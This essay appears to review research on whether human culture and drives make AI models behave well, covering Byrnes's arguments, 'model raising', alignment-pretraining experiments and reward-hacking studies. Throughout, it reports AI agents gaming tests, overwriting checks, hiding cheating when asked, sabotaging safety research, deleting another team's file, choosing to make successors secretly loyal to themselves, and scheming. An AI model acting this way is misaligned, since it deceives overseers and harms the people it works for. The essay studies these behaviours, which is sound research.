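Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 times, so on these numbers pretraining supplies 95 per cent of the doublings. But about eight doublings are enough to turn something a model does once in a thousand attempts into something it does almost once in three. Even if the writers the model imitates are mostly decent, a small amount of further training could make scheming common in a pretrained model that occasionally schemes against its users.

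Byrnes's fear is roughly that some of a pretrained model's nice behaviour would turn into betrayal once betrayal became advantageous, while the rest would stay nice. Most people who write nicely online aren't plotting anything, so the model starts with much more genuine niceness than treachery. Training on people's preferences removes rudeness and rambling, but it can't distinguish genuine niceness from a convincing imitation. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to favour treachery. Better-designed tasks should slow this shift, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could stop it.

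Byrnes is more worried about a different kind of AI, which would learn from rewards much as brains do rather than by imitating text. It would be nice only if programmers built something like Approval Reward into it. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes notes that language models already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, having learned this from people. He takes no side on whether this behaviour will last as they become more powerful.

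### Giving an AI human drives

If children absorb norms because of their drives, developers could try giving an AI the same drives. Byrnes is working on a version of this idea, but warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) against copying human drives slavishly. Those drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and they may have different effects under other conditions. Byrnes would also leave out some drives, such as the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer.

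Even the drives worth keeping could lead an AI to do harm. If an AI's only social reward were other people's pleasure, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks it would also need something like Approval Reward, which leads people to respect what others want. Whose feelings people care about depends partly on inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, and an AI with badly adapted detectors might care deeply about teddy bears and not at all about people.

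The desire for approval may also restrain people partly because others could catch them misbehaving. A far more powerful AI might be certain that nobody could catch it, or might alter people's brains to make them admire it. But people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't manipulate. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on how serious this problem is.

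The warning also counts against premise 3 of the regress objection. If human drives lead to human values only in a human body and at a human pace, then the drives alone didn't determine the values.

### Model raising

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose teaching values through the training text. They think developers teach values too late, after the model has acquired most of its skills from many authors with different outlooks. They would rewrite the text as the experiences of a single person. The model would read an account by someone reading *Moby-Dick* rather than the bare text of the novel. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Lessons would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard ethical dilemmas. The text would express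 the chosen values "from training token 1 onward", which Aydin and colleagues hope would make values hard to separate from skills.

Comparing this proposal to bringing up a child doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. The person who listens to the grandfather is a character in the text, and the model learns to predict what that character will say. Nothing in the proposal makes the grandfather's approval rewarding to the model. Rewriting might still help by giving the model a better person to imitate.

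The plan also faces a regress. There is too much text for people to rewrite by hand, so existing models would do it, and Aydin and colleagues consider those models' values superficial. They reply that a model can teach well enough as long as nobody is trying to trick it. But the teaching model's values came from post-training by people, who had both human drives and a human upbringing. The new model would thus inherit the results of human drives through two layers of teaching without having those drives itself.

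Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with firm values would be harder to adapt to new purposes. They report no experiment, but their proposal makes a prediction that others can test, as do the other positions:

| Position | What we should expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: culture needs the right machinery | Models can imitate kindness without being kind, so good behaviour in familiar situations is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones |
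| Byrnes: imitation makes current models nice | Models behave much like the people or characters they imitate, and become more ruthless as reinforcement learning contributes more |
| Byrnes: drives depend on their setting | An AI with human social drives may still develop values that aren't human |
| Aydin and colleagues: values should come first | Values that run through the text from the beginning survive later training better than values added near the end |

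Nobody has built an AI with human social drives, so there is no evidence on that prediction yet.

### Changing what a model reads

In January 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on whether training a model on text about cheating makes it cheat. They further trained pretrained models on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Some documents said that Claude tends to cheat to get reward, and others said that it never does. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on the documents saying that Claude cheats became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their work. Post-training similar to that of a commercial model removed the most blatant cheating but left some subtler effects.

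In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that covered the whole of pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which were about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

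The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model had to design its successor, and could either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbooks and held them back to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

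Percentage of answers in which the model chose the bad option, before post-training:

| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Training on stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to situations the stories didn't cover and partly survived post-training. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

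This is strong evidence that culture can change the behaviour of a learner without human drives, so the detached lever argument is wrong if it means culture has no effect on such a learner. But the result fits Byrnes's account at least as well. The models had learned to predict what an AI assistant would do, and the stories changed what they predicted. The questions don't test whether a model would do the same with real power, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

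The results on timing are less favourable to model raising. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the good stories only in the final 1 per cent of pretraining, using about a tenth as many stories as for the model trained on them throughout. After post-training, the late-trained model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the other. Before post-training, late stories had worked better than early ones. So there seems to be little need to start at the first token, at least with stories of this kind. The experiment didn't test first-person text or carefully ordered lessons, which might work differently.

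Training on stories about bad behaviour made the model behave slightly worse at first, but after post-training it chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the stage at which Byrnes expects niceness to wear away. The good stories also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

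### Conventions among language models

Language models can also develop shared practices of their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

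The groups still came to agree on a letter. With three of the four models tested, they agreed by about the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 took little longer.

Some letters also won more often than others, even when the copies showed no significant preference in their first game. The bias came from how the copies reacted to experience. In one version with only two letters, M and Q, copies that had failed to match twice picked M 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, copies picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this added up over many games. A large enough minority that always used the other letter could convert the whole group, and fewer copies were needed to overturn a letter that groups were less inclined to choose.

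So a group can develop a convention without hunger, pain or a wish to be liked, and nobody could have predicted from its members' first choices which convention it would be. This resembles the evidence that human drives don't determine which norms a society has. But the instructions rewarded agreement, so the models had a reason to match one another. As with the signers in Nicaragua, the convention required no sacrifice or enforcement.

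Cheating is closer to real norms. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to study whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents could cheat by passing the visible tests without properly doing the work. When agents were told that work passing these tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated even without seeing any earlier work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't.

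Disapproval did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. We would expect this of learners that copy what they see and care little about a reviewer's opinion. A child who saw a classmate told off for copying would probably take more notice. But the agents may also have worked out that the cheat would pass the tests, in which case they were pursuing the goal they had been given.

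### Comparing how often models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

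All these models learned from a great deal of human writing, and none has human drives, so exposure to human culture alone can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference. The comparison only suggests that training objectives matter, because the models also differ in size, ability, pretraining text and safety training, and companies publish few details of any of these. Some models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

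The estimates are imprecise too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Models from the same company can also differ more than models from rival companies. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Another test ranked the companies differently. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and that OpenAI's three models cheated more often than Anthropic's two. The institute thought cheating depended largely on how developers had trained a model, not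 only on how capable it was.

Gray Swan's results don't fit a simple version of Byrnes's prediction, in which more reinforcement learning always means worse behaviour. Some of the newest models cheated least, although their developers had probably used at least as much reinforcement learning as before, so developers can evidently train models to cheat less. Byrnes could reply that developers may have trained away only the cheating they can detect. OpenAI reports that several leading models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. Anthropic reports that cheating in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

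### Changing what a model gets rewarded for

Experiments that change the rewards provide better evidence than comparisons between finished products. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training set-ups with deliberate flaws. In one, a model could alter the field that recorded its score instead of solving the task. Models learned to exploit the flaws in all four without being told to. This supports Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning can teach unwanted behaviour, whatever the model learned from human writing beforehand.

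A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that human writing still affects what a model learns from such rewards. The Decoder reports that researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point, it began to misbehave more on every measure they tracked, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. It also sabotaged research on AI safety, which nobody had trained it to do.

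The researchers then varied what they told the model about cheating. Strict instructions not to cheat made lying and sabotage more likely. When they said cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward favoured the same cheating in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The researchers' explanation was that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When it cheated against instructions, it came to act like a character who would also lie and sabotage. When it had permission, cheating was more like bluffing in a card game, which people do without becoming liars elsewhere.
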